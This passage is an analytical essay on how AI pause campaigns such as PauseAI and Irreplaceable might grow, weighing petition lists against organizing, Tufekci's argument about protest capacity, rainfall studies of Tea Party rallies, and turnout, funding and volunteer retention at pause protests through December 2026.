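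A pause group could follow this advice by privately asking each new signer why AI worries them, before asking for anything else. This approach is harder to reconcile with Wiblin's advice to post about AI in public. A public post may embolden other worried people, while a private act may better prepare the supporter for the next step, so the choice depends on whether the group wants to change public discussion or find volunteers. However, the experiments measured small favors soon after the token act, such as giving fifty cents more, which is weak evidence about larger commitments like running a local group.

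### The case for large lists

Karpf argues that critics of online petitions are wrong to compare an email to Congress with a town meeting, which makes the email look feeble. Such emails mostly replaced the preprinted postcards and form letters that advocacy groups were already sending before the web. Critics also look at the click in isolation, while a well-run group follows it with further requests.

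Karpf's main example is MoveOn, an American progressive group that began in 1998 as an email petition asking Congress to censure President Clinton and move on. It grew to millions of members, counting everyone on its email list as a member. *The MoveOn Effect* (2012) describes how a small staff learns from so many people. The staff tests different versions of an email on small samples of the list, then sends the one that gets the best response to everyone else. If few people respond to an issue, the staff can drop it. The staff also surveys members and uses the list to find hosts for house parties or vigils in particular districts.

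Karpf argues that a click gives staff information even if it has no effect on Congress. An older association that received a check from each member once a year learned much less about what its members wanted. By clicking, MoveOn members can influence its priorities without attending a meeting. But staff decide what to test, and the results show what people will click on today, which may differ from what they would choose after talking it over.

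A small group can't learn nearly as much from testing its emails. To reliably tell an email with a 4 percent response rate from one with a 3 percent rate, staff need to send each version to about 5,300 people. PauseAI may be too small for such a test. The Future of Life Institute could run several with the 125,000 people who signed its superintelligence statement, if it can contact them.

Occasional participants can also matter a great deal as a group. *Is Slacktivism Underrated?* cites Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2015), who found that casual online participants in a protest each contributed little, but their combined contribution rivaled that of the most committed. That study looked at how protest messages spread on Twitter, whereas the Darfur result from Lewis and colleagues, in which 1 percent of members accounted for most of the growth, concerned recruitment and money. A casual participant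 can pass on a message as well as anyone else, so having many participants helps more with publicity than with work that only a few people will do.

Facebook's experiment during the 2010 congressional elections shows how a tiny effect can add up across a large audience. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) reported that about 60 million Americans saw a reminder to vote with the faces of friends who said they had voted. They were only about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw the reminder without the faces. But Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 340,000 additional votes, most of them from friends of the people who saw it, and that close friends had the most influence. An increase of 0.4 points among 3,000 supporters of a pause group would be 12 people.

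### When breadth beats depth

A large group can produce more active supporters than a small one even if a smaller share of its members agree to act, but only if it is large enough. Suppose two groups have the same budget. One collects 100,000 signatures, and the other spends its money on meetings and gets to know 2,000 people. Each then asks its supporters to do something demanding, such as running a local event. If 0.24 percent of the petition signers agree, which was the donation rate for Save Darfur, that group gets 240 people. If 8 percent of the people from the meetings agree, the top of the usual range for mail appeals, the other group gets 160. Both rates come from fundraising, so they are only a rough guide to how many people would run an event.

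The petition group gets 240 active people and the meetings group gets 160. The petition produced more because it reached 50 times as many people, while the share who became active was only 33 times lower. With fewer than about 67,000 signatures, it would have produced fewer active people than the meetings.

The result can change if people leave at different rates. Suppose 40 percent of the petition group's active people stay from one year to the next, compared with 80 percent in the meetings group, where people know each other. These percentages are invented, but higher retention in the meetings group fits McAdam's finding that the Freedom Summer volunteers who stayed active were those who kept up their ties.

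| Active people | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One petition | 240 | 96 | 38 | 15 |
| One round of meetings | 160 | 128 | 102 | 82 |
| A new petition every year | 240 | 336 | 374 | 390 |
| New meetings every year | 160 | 288 | 390 | 472 |

The petition is the better choice for a single day of action, but after a year the group that held meetings has more people left. Repeating the petition every year keeps the petition group ahead for longer, but the meetings group still overtakes it by the second year because it loses fewer people. If both groups kept people equally well, the petition group would stay ahead. The argument for meetings in this example therefore depends entirely on whether personal ties keep people active, which neither the Darfur study nor the experiments with token support measured.

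A group could also collect the signatures and then spend some money on getting to know the 240 people who volunteered. If 80 percent of them stayed each year, 123 would be left after three years, more than from either a single petition or a single round of meetings. The most active chapters Han studied combined mobilizing and organizing similarly. PauseAI may be less short of signatures than of people to train its applicants, since it already has more applicants than it can take in. Until it has more trainers, another successful petition would mostly add to the number of applicants waiting.

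## What a large protest shows about a movement's capacity

Raemon's hope that 100,000 marchers in Washington would impress politicians is reasonable, since marching takes much more effort than signing a petition. But Tufekci (2017) argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* that politicians can learn less from a huge crowd than they could in 1963, because organizers can now assemble one with far less work.

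### Tufekci's argument

Her argument has five steps.

1. Politicians respond to a protest mainly as a signal of what else the people behind it could do.
2. Before the internet, nobody could gather a huge crowd without months of shared work, so a huge crowd was good evidence of a capable movement.
3. Digital tools let people gather the same crowd while skipping most of that work.
4. The same crowd is therefore weaker evidence of capacity, and politicians can more safely ignore it.
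5. People who skip the work also miss the practice it would have given them, so the movement really is less capable.

Tufekci borrows the idea of a signal from biology. Gazelles sometimes leap high in the air while grazing, which makes them easier for a lion to see. Only a fit gazelle can jump like that, so the lion does better to chase another one. If unfit gazelles could jump as high, the lion would learn nothing from the leap. Similarly, it takes no effort for a movement to announce that its opponents will lose their seats. Rallies in hundreds of vulnerable politicians' districts are harder to dismiss, because they show that voters there care enough to turn up.

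She doubts that numbers alone give protesters power, since most people stay home even during revolutions. At most about 10 percent of Iranians joined the protests of 1979. Americans protested against the Vietnam War for years, and Richard Nixon still won re-election by a landslide in 1972.

According to Tufekci, politicians look for three kinds of capacity in a movement. Narrative capacity is the ability to get attention for an issue and have the public take the movement's account of it seriously. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt normal business and keep doing so despite arrests or a backlash. Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to make politicians fear for their seats or to change how institutions behave. By these definitions, Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's doors was mostly a narrative act, since Tufekci distinguishes a brief, orderly interruption, after which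 business resumes, from one that lasts.

Without practice in organizing, people don't build what Zeynep Tufekci calls network internalities, the trust and skill they need to make decisions together. Her best example is the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956. Black residents ran a carpool of about 325 cars from five in the morning until ten at night, and held many meetings to keep it going. A spreadsheet would have made many of those meetings unnecessary, but the meetings also gave residents practice in making decisions, which they needed when the city banned carpools and somebody bombed Martin Luther King's house.

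### Washington in 1963 and Zuccotti Park in 2011

Tufekci's main comparison is between the March on Washington, at which King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech, and Occupy Wall Street.

Bayard Rustin, who had organized protests for decades, ran the logistics of the 1963 march. Hundreds of people worked on it directly for two months, with paper forms and index cards, and the staff met at the end of almost every day. The organizers had to get hundreds of thousands of people into a largely segregated city and out again before night. They assigned each bus a parking place, set up 22 first-aid stations and kept mayonnaise out of the sandwiches because it might spoil in the August heat. Rustin insisted on a $16,000 sound system, although most marches rented one for $1,000 or $2,000, and he persuaded unions to pay for it. Somebody sabotaged the system the night before the march, and the organizers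 got the Justice Department to send army technicians to rebuild it.

The organizers also had to settle quarrels. John Lewis, who chaired the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, planned to call the government's civil rights bill "too little and too late". Other leaders thought his speech too radical, and he agreed to change it only after King and others appealed to him in person. Tufekci's book says the preparation took six months, while her January 2017 article, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2017), says nine. Officials who watched the march go smoothly had good reason to think its organizers could do other difficult things. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year.

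Occupy began in June 2011, when the Canadian magazine *Adbusters* emailed its 90,000 subscribers to say that America needed its own Tahrir, a reference to the Cairo square that protesters had occupied that winter. About a thousand people came to the first assembly in New York on 17 September, and some stayed overnight in Zuccotti Park. The *New York Times* did not cover them for eight days. Supporters publicized the occupation themselves, on nearly 400 Facebook pages in the first month, and protests spread to almost a thousand cities.

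By Tufekci's account, Occupy had great narrative capacity and almost no electoral capacity. It got Americans talking about inequality and the richest 1 percent. But it put up no challengers to members of Congress, and the taxes its supporters discussed did not become law in the next four years. Its assembly worked by consensus, so one person could block a decision. After the police cleared the park, the movement could not agree on what to do instead, which Tufekci calls a tactical freeze.

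Tufekci's comparison is vivid, but it sets one of the best-organized marches in American history, the 1963 March on Washington, beside a movement that was a few weeks old. She acknowledges that the march followed years of work while Occupy was just beginning, and for that reason she thinks it is wrong to call Occupy a failure. The marchers also had a bill before Congress to support. Occupy had none, so a legislator who was impressed by it would have had to work out for himself what to vote for.

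The Tea Party is a better comparison. This conservative movement also spread online, after a television commentator's rant against mortgage relief in February 2009, and it had no official leaders either. But its supporters wanted to elect people. They learned congressional procedure in detail, backed challengers in Republican primaries and soon had a caucus of up to sixty members in the House. Tufekci attributes the difference to political culture and, in part, to wealthy donors. If she is right, growing fast online does not by itself prevent a movement from gaining electoral capacity.

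### Rain on the Tea Party

Researchers can also use the Tea Party to test whether a quickly assembled crowd changes anything. The movement's first big national rallies took place on 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, eight weeks after the television rant. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Conservative places presumably had bigger rallies and would have voted Republican anyway, so comparing places with large and small rallies would show little about the rallies' effect.

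Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, got around this by comparing counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with counties that were equally likely to get rain in April but stayed dry. The two groups had voted similarly in 2008. Rain cut attendance by about half, and the difference lasted. The table gives the results per 100,000 residents.

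| | Average across counties | Extra in counties that stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a rally in April 2009 | 161 | 82 |
| Had a profile as a local Tea Party organizer in 2010 | 58 | 8 |
| Attended a rally in April 2010 | 70 | 65 |
| Voted Republican for the House in November 2010 | 14,970 | 1,040 |

Each extra Tea Party protester was associated with about 12 extra Republican votes, and the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 percentage points higher in counties that stayed dry on the day of the protests. In October 2010 surveys, the share of people who strongly supported the Tea Party averaged 12 percent and was 5.7 points higher in dry districts. House members from those districts cast roughly one more conservative vote out of every 24 in 2010, and Democratic members were 9 points more likely to retire.

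These are large effects for one afternoon's weather. To test whether chance could have produced them, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with the rainfall of 627 other April days, when no Tea Party rallies took place. About 9 percent of those days gave an estimated effect on the Republican vote at least as large in either direction, which makes the evidence suggestive but not overwhelming. The evidence is stronger for all the outcomes taken together, with a figure of 3 percent.

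The number of votes per protester is less certain than the overall effect of the weather. Rain may have made the rallies less inspiring for those who did come, and it reduced newspaper coverage by 20 to 25 percent that week, so attendance may not explain the whole effect. Madestam and colleagues also estimate that the rallies won Republicans between 3.2 and 5.8 million votes nationwide. They presumably used a different version of their estimates for this total, because it works out at about seven votes per protester, which is still a lot.

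Rain is useful for testing Tufekci's argument because it has nothing to do with how well a local Tea Party had prepared. The extra people in counties where it stayed dry were therefore not a sign of better organization. More organizers, bigger rallies and more votes still followed in those counties, so in this case the crowd created new capacity.

Madestam and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about politicians. The gap between wet and dry districts was at least as wide in 2010 as in 2009. It should have narrowed if members of Congress had used the rallies only to learn what their voters already wanted, because they would have allowed for the rain, or at least corrected their mistakes as they learned more from polls and elections. The most likely explanation is that the rallies changed what voters wanted.

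### The crowd or the groups that came after it

The rallies may have changed votes directly, or indirectly by producing local groups that then campaigned for a year and a half. Madestam and colleagues cite interviews by the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that the founders of local Tea Parties had often first met at a rally. These groups then held regular meetings, and the movement put more effort into raising money and building local organizations than into further protests.

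If the groups account for all the extra votes, the 8 extra organizers per 100,000 residents would have had to win about 1,040 votes, or about 130 each. That isn't absurd over 18 months with volunteers helping, and the count of online profiles surely missed many active people. But marchers also talked to their families, which could have won votes too. Madestam and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of persuasion by friends, stronger organization and the habit of protesting with their data, though habit alone couldn't produce more votes than there were protesters.

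Some of the groups would not have existed without the crowd, so the two are not really competing explanations for the votes. A pause campaign would want to know whether the votes would have come if everyone had gone home after the rally and formed no groups. The study can't show this because the Tea Party formed groups in so many places. A test would need towns with equally large rallies where, for some unrelated reason, only half formed groups.

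Tea Party supporters also had a big advantage over pause supporters. Voters they persuaded could choose a Republican in nearly every district, and the Republicans were the opposition in a midterm election, when the president's party usually loses seats. Voters persuaded to want an AI pause may find no candidate who supports one.

### The Women's March

The Women's March of 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration, grew even faster. According to Democratic Erosion (2018), it began with a social media post, which spread so widely that a panel formed to organize an event. About three million people marched across the United States. Tufekci granted that the march took a lot of work, but less than one of that size once would have.

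Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, found that the rainfall method didn't work because rain did not keep people away. If anything, attendance was higher where it rained. They then used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictor of attendance from 50 weather measures, which was how unusual the day's temperature was for January. With this measure, they estimated that 1,000 more protesters in a county, the size of an average march, led to about 3,000 more votes for women and ethnic minority candidates in the 2018 House elections and raised those candidates' share of the county's vote by about 13 percentage points. Most of the additional votes went to white women, and turnout rose too.

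This is weaker evidence than the Tea Party study. Attendance was lower where the day was unusually warm, while most people would expect the opposite for a march in January, so temperature may reflect some other difference between regions. Larreboure and González checked that temperatures on the same date in earlier years did not predict attendance, and that the 2017 temperatures were unrelated to earlier voting after adjusting for differences between counties. Those checks help, but an effect of 13 points from one march is still hard to believe. Votes for women also depend on whether any women are running.

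Trump's victory is the obvious rival explanation for what happened nationally. *A Trump Effect?*, a study of potential candidates and the 2018 results, dates the surge in women's political engagement from his oath of office, the day before the march. Many of the marchers might have become active without the march. WHYY's *The women's wave* describes one who had rarely voted in midterm or local elections. Afterwards she tried to vote in all of them, gave money to candidates and helped with a fundraiser. Her story doesn't show whether the march or the president led her to change.

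Mitchell points out in *The Women's March and the Blue Wave* that the biggest marches took place in safely Democratic districts, where the marchers' votes could not unseat anyone. This fits Tufekci's view that a crowd's location can matter as much as its size. Mitchell's point is also a problem for a campaign that marches in San Francisco, though Trazzi's first march there targeted companies rather than members of Congress.

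A year later, between 1.6 and 2.5 million people marched again. On the Media's *The Power of a Protest* reported that the Sunday political talk shows hardly mentioned it and the only significant discussion lasted 20 seconds. So the marchers' narrative capacity had shrunk even though the crowd was still enormous. If Larreboure and González are right, the marchers' effect on votes was still to come that November, and television coverage was a poor measure of their influence.

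Other research suggests that protests affect elections. *How Protests Can Swing Elections*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that a wave of liberal protest in a congressional district can raise the Democrat's vote share by 2 percent and cut the Republican's by 6 percent, and that conservative protests show a similar pattern in reverse. Liberal protests also drew stronger Democratic challengers into races. *Do Protests Work?* examines a literature review by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, and concludes that the group's core claims hold up but that it overstated the strength of some of the evidence.

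### Whether politicians ask how a crowd came together

Tufekci assumes that politicians can tell whether a crowd was easy or hard to organize. They may look only at its size, in which case a crowd that was easy to organize would influence them as much as an equally large one that took more work.

Tufekci's own book describes a case in which members of Congress seem to have misread a protest. In 2012 Congress was considering SOPA and PIPA, copyright bills that many internet users saw as a threat to free speech. On the day of the protest against them, Google and Tumblr offered visitors a free call to their representative. Thousands of people called, and a congressional staffer told Tufekci that members "freaked out". Nearly all the bills' supporters changed sides. Tufekci thinks that members mistook the calls for a grassroots movement when the real power belonged to the technology companies,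 and that the same tactic would frighten them less the next time. But they may not have been mistaken, because the opposition of several giant companies is a good reason to drop a bill.

If a large protest leads politicians to overestimate how many people would vote on an issue, that one mistake may be enough to kill a bill. It would be much less useful to supporters of a pause, because their opponents would have years to find out the real number.

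Tufekci cites the 2003 American march against the invasion of Iraq as a protest that politicians judged correctly. President George W. Bush compared the protesters to a focus group and went to war, and she argues that ignoring them did not hurt him electorally. This is consistent with her theory, but one would expect the same of a president who had already made up his mind. The Vietnam protesters, who had no digital tools, didn't stop Nixon's re-election either. By 2024 Tufekci had gone further and argued that the powerful had "outmaneuvered" protesters. Chief Organizer's *Have Mass Protests Lost Their Power?* (2024), a reply by an organizer who admires her work, suggests that she may be right about this for the wrong reasons.

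The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to display four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They show worthiness by behaving soberly or bringing clergy and mothers with children, unity by singing or wearing the same badge, and commitment by turning out in bad weather or risking arrest. Tilly suggested that the four qualities multiply, so a huge crowd with no unity counts for very little.

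Digital tools have made it easier to gather large numbers of people, but have done much less to help movements show worthiness, unity or commitment. A hashtag saves organizers months of work, but protesters still have to travel. Someone who gives up a Saturday and buys a ticket to Washington shows commitment, even if she heard about the march only the week before. The main gap in Tufekci's argument, it seems to me, is that she concentrates on the work of organizing a protest and says less about what people give up to attend.

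The 2009 tax protests offer a rough check on Tilly's list, because rain made the rallies smaller in some counties. People who protested in the rain presumably looked more committed than those who protested in the sun, but their rallies led to fewer votes and fewer organizers. In this case, at least, extra numbers mattered more than visible commitment.

### What is left of the argument

Tufekci is probably right that a big crowd is now poor evidence of an organization behind it. Brownstein and Madva, in *The Golden Age of Protest Is Now*, note that by some estimates six of the eight largest protests in American history have taken place since 2017. Anger at Trump explains some of that, but the ease of gathering people probably does too.

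A crowd that gathers quickly can still have an effect. The Tea Party rallies came together in eight weeks and apparently moved votes, and the Women's March may have too. The movement behind such a crowd can also become more capable later. Zeynep Tufekci's claim about network internalities, that people learn to decide together by working together, rests mostly on case histories, which make it plausible. But Tea Party supporters did much of that work after their first rallies, while Occupy's supporters could not agree on how to do it.

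This weakens the capacity-deficit argument where it relies on fast online growth as evidence that a movement lacks capacity. A pause group that grew quickly may still develop leaders if its supporters meet again after the march and have something to do. If the "Don't Build It" march reaches its goal of 100,000 pledges, the organizers could fill each bus with people from the same congressional district so that they meet some of their neighbors on the trip.

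## How AI pause protests have grown, and who stays

The Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people to its rallies within eight weeks, and the Women's March drew about three million. The pause campaigns started much more slowly. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, quotes Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, on the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023: "There were just the two of us." PauseAI's first action, in May of that year, drew a handful of people, according to da Rui and Fournes. By October 2023 PauseAI was active in several countries, and *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* invited people to protests at seven places in six of them. In February 2026, PauseAI (2026) announced a new largest protest, with a little over 300 marchers.

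### Protests from May 2023 to December 2026

Reporters counted some of the later crowds and organizers counted others. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen people at a software conference on 17 September, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) gives the same figure for a rally at OpenAI's office in October. The largest and least certain figure is for PauseAI's rally of 21 November, which Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts at about 1,000 people without saying who counted. The figure may be PauseAI's own. The file name of a photograph in solidaritéS's *Vers l'IA-pocalypse?* (2026) places that rally in London. The Stockholm figure comes from Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish news reports.

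| Date | Place | Organizer | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels | PauseAI | A handful | PauseAI |
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | 2 | Its director |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven places in six countries | PauseAI and others | No figure | |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 | The organizers |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 200 expected | Its organizer, beforehand |
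| Mid-September 2026 | Berlin | PauseAI | No figure | |
| 15 or 16 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | No figure | |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, software conference | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | Some 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | About two dozen at OpenAI; no national figure | KQED |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris, San Francisco, New York and Washington | Stop the AI Race, with PauseAI's French branch in Paris | No figure | |
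| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | About 1,000 | Unclear |
| 5 December 2026 | Stockholm | PauseAI's Swedish branch | Several hundred | Swedish media |
| 5 December 2026 | London, to Downing Street | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Mills |

The London march of 5 December called for regulation of AI, not a pause. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asked for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" and complained of surveillance, misinformation and data centers. The group says it is not anti-AI. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions. An assembly might choose a pause, or it might choose cheaper electricity and let AI development continue. Counting this march as a pause protest would overstate support for a pause.

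The February march demanded a pause, though the marchers didn't all have the same reasons. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's article, someone who was there disputes their report that the assembly afterward persuaded people to support a pause. The commenter says that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organizers had agreed on the pause demand before the march. If the commenter is right, the assembly is poor evidence that the march won anyone over.

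The marches of 14 November had the clearest link to a treaty. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* explains that President Trump was due to leave for China four days later and meet Xi Jinping there. The organizers wanted the two presidents to agree to end the AI race, so they planned a route from the American embassy to the Chinese one, as Boero (2026) describes in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

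All the reported crowds in the hundreds gathered on a Saturday, while the two crowds of two dozen gathered on a Thursday morning and a Tuesday. The day of the week may therefore explain part of the difference in turnout between London and San Francisco. Irreplaceable chose a weekday because a walkout means leaving work or class. It writes on its walkout page that people "walked out in 1982", but that protest, when a million people filled Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze, was also on a Saturday.

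### The September surge

Interest in the pause campaigns jumped in September 2026, after a series of news events that the campaigns had done little to cause. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Within days, current and former employees of AI companies issued warnings, which Irreplaceable collected to promote its walkout. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 10 September, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called for a slowdown.

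Chief executives of AI companies then joined the calls to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly, and on 14 September OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. By then the calls were international news, covered for example in Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026).

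Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Miller told him that the group had grown steadily for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The warnings were not the only cause, because news of AI agents hacking companies had also alarmed people. But the British sign-ups help to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the other American developments. The Sanders–Casar bill would not bind the British government, and Irreplaceable campaigns in the United States, so neither is likely to explain much of the surge in Britain. In the United States, the bill, the warnings and Irreplaceable's launch came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

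PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street that week. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday, but IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 16 September. PauseAI also held a rally in Berlin, which Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) describes as one of the first of its kind in Germany. The article's headline is a question about why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets.

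PauseAI Germany had been busy with other work and had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, according to da Rui and Fournes. A branch can be quite effective with legislators and have hardly any experience of drawing a crowd, so the size of its first rally is weak evidence of how good it is at other work.

The sign-ups also look less impressive beside the turnout in November. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. If 1,000 people came to the London rally ten weeks later, they were at most 5 percent of the new supporters, even if all of them had signed up in September. The true share must have been lower, because some of the crowd had surely been supporters for longer. Still, many of the new supporters probably live far from London, and a 5 percent response would be normal for a fundraising appeal sent by mail.

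### Irreplaceable and the October walkout

Until the summer of 2026, most protesters came through groups that worked only on AI. Irreplaceable changed that in the United States. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions founded it, according to KQED. The walkout's partners included the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the environmental group Food & Water Watch, all of which had supporters before they took up AI.

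The walkout reached some 50 cities and college campuses, far more places than any earlier protest against AI on this list. At OpenAI's office in San Francisco, about two dozen people held signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If every site had drawn the same number, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. The real total could be several times higher, since students can leave a lecture more easily than most people can leave a job. Still, the coalition of 18 partners had hoped for far more than two dozen people at OpenAI's office.

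Established groups help a new campaign only if their members take part. A partner can add its logo to a web page after one phone call, but to get its members to leave work, it needs leaders they follow. A walkout is therefore a fairly good structure test in McAlevey's sense, provided each partner reports how many members it asked to walk out and how many did.

On 17 October, three days before the walkout, Americans protested against President Trump in the No Kings demonstrations. International Viewpoint's *Millions Join No Kings Demonstrations for Free and Fair Elections* puts attendance at 7 to 9 million people in some 3,000 places, an average of 2,300 to 3,000 per place. Participants' placards, speeches and chants attacked the spread of data centers and the unregulated expansion of AI, along with the war on Iran and fuel prices.

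If one in a thousand of those protesters had come back on the Tuesday, the walkout would have gained 7,000 to 9,000 people, or at least 140 in each of 50 places. Some of the gap is easy to explain, because No Kings took place on a Saturday two and a half weeks before an election and was the fourth protest in a series led by large organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Many of its participants were in their 60s and 70s and few were young, whereas Irreplaceable was also trying to reach campuses. Even so, the comparison shows that Americans who worry about AI have not simply given up on protesting. It suggests that many of them will march about AI when the protest also covers other grievances and an election is near.

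Irreplaceable plans something similar. It wants to bring "millions of people into the fight" by starting from their anger about electricity bills, layoffs and what AI does to children. In 2029 it would press a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days, in time for its January 2030 deadline.

The plan depends on people staying for years. Irreplaceable promises that members of Congress who side with AI companies in 2029 will face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". If 200 members sided with the companies and 200 people confronted each one, the campaign would need 40,000 people in the right districts. If it kept 80 percent of its active supporters each year and recruited nobody else, it would need about 78,000 at the end of 2026. If it kept only 40 percent, it would need 625,000. New recruits could make up the difference, but organizers would have to find and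 train them every year.

### Slow growth or fast growth

PauseAI grew up online, on the chat service Discord, but took more than three years to bring 1,000 people to a street protest. For most of that time its members held weekly calls, handed out flyers, and wrote to politicians, the months of dull shared work that, in Tufekci's account, Occupy's supporters skipped. In the usual account, online movements grow faster than their members can learn to work together, and then collapse, but rapid growth does not explain whatever PauseAI lacked before September 2026.

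The protests have grown slowly in absolute numbers but quickly in percentage terms. Turnout at PauseAI UK's London protests rose from 2 people sometime in 2023 to about 300 in February 2026. If the first protest was in mid-2023, turnout doubled roughly every four and a half months. It then doubled about every five months, from 300 in February to 1,000 in November. These few figures fit Miller's description of an "exponential curve".

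This calculation rests on only three protests, and a difference of a couple of people could have changed it. If ten people had come to the first one, the early doubling time would have been about six and a half months. Still, the November crowd was no bigger than the earlier trend would have predicted, even though tens of thousands of people had signed up in between. So far, the surge seems to have added far more people to the list than to the protests.

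If turnout kept doubling every five months, PauseAI would reach a crowd of 100,000, the number MIRI wants in Washington, around September 2029. There is no good reason to expect such regular growth for so long, and even that date falls after the first hundred days in which Irreplaceable hopes to have its laws under way. Meeting the campaigns' own timetable would therefore require a jump in participation.

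San Francisco doesn't show the same growth. Stop the AI Race expected about 200 people in July and drew two dozen in September, after a week of alarming headlines, and the October rally was no larger. These figures don't establish a decline, because the events were of different kinds and on different days, and the July figure is a forecast. But London's growth shouldn't be treated as typical of the whole movement.

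The campaigns' problem up to September 2026 is therefore better described as slow growth than as fast growth, but that doesn't explain its cause. Crowds would stay small if too few people could recruit others, as the capacity-deficit argument predicts, but also if the public found the danger too remote. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* takes a more hopeful view and compares potential supporters to an audience that likes the music but has not started dancing. That fits the polls quite well, but it doesn't settle whether potential supporters need an invitation or a better reason to join.

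Since September there has also been the more familiar danger of a sudden collapse in support. A campaign that gains tens of thousands of names in a few days because of news it didn't make may lose most of them when coverage fades. The November rally was larger than February's, so this hasn't happened yet. But ten weeks is too short to rule it out, since the Women's March still drew well over a million people a year after its first march.

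### Money and newcomers

PauseAI was short of money when the surge came. It had spent less than $200,000 a year on average since 2023. Around June 2026, da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would run out in October. They estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. The survival budget was higher than its average spending because PauseAI had begun hiring an executive team and country organizers in December 2025. Professional staff may help a movement last, but it has to keep paying their salaries when protest activity is low.

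PauseAI did not close in October. It held its largest rally on 21 November, and its Swedish branch marched two weeks later. It does not appear to have announced who covered the funding gap or for how long. A rally is weak evidence of healthy finances, since volunteers can hold one for very little money. A volunteer who commented on the June article asked what would happen to local projects if the central organization ran out of money, which anyone considering volunteering would want to know.

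Whether a national group could carry on alone probably depends on the country. PauseAI France had more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, so it could presumably last for a while. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run and relied on money from the international body that was due to last only until the end of June 2026. It still protested in September, so it evidently found a way to keep going.

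PauseAI also had too few people to welcome newcomers. Even before the surge, the organization as a whole could not take in all of its roughly 200 volunteer applicants a month, although da Rui and Fournes wrote that some branches could cope. By a rough calculation, if PauseAI had 25 national and local leaders and each met eight applicants a month, they could just about see everyone. For a leader with a job, that means about two extra conversations a week on top of running the group.

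Those 25 leaders could not have met everyone who signed up in September. Each would have had to meet 800 of the 20,000 new people, which would have taken more than eight years at the same rate. But most people who sign up don't want to volunteer. If one in a hundred did, the surge would have added 200 applicants, as many as PauseAI gets in an ordinary month, and the group might have coped. How much the surge overwhelmed it depends almost entirely on the share of people who wanted to volunteer.

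Da Rui and Fournes had expected something like this. They borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler for a sudden burst of participation that helps a movement only if the movement is ready. PauseAI had built a first version of a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the resulting message helped them explain the news to people they knew. Such a system is useful in a week like the second week of September because it prepares existing volunteers to speak, but it does not give new ones a role.

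Fournes said he was more than 80 percent confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the money, which he was asking for at the time. A donor could test his prediction by first paying for organizers in a few branches and seeing whether more of those branches' September recruits were still active the following spring.

### Measuring who stays

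Some people have stayed and taken on larger roles. Miller was one of the two people at PauseAI UK's first protest and now runs the group. In comments on da Rui and Fournes's article, a man who joined in 2025 says he attended the Brussels training conference and now leads the Spanish branch. A software developer who joined in January 2026 quit his job after the same conference and has volunteered full time since March. According to PauseAI UK, several attendees later met their own members of the European Parliament.

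People who left have no reason to write such comments. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes a more typical case, someone whose first protest of any kind was the February march. The writer expects superintelligence to kill everyone, which should make them an ideal recruit, but they came away with mixed feelings and consider some other worries about AI, such as water use, dumb. A broader coalition brings in more people but may also put off some of the most convinced. We would need to count who returns to know which effect is larger.

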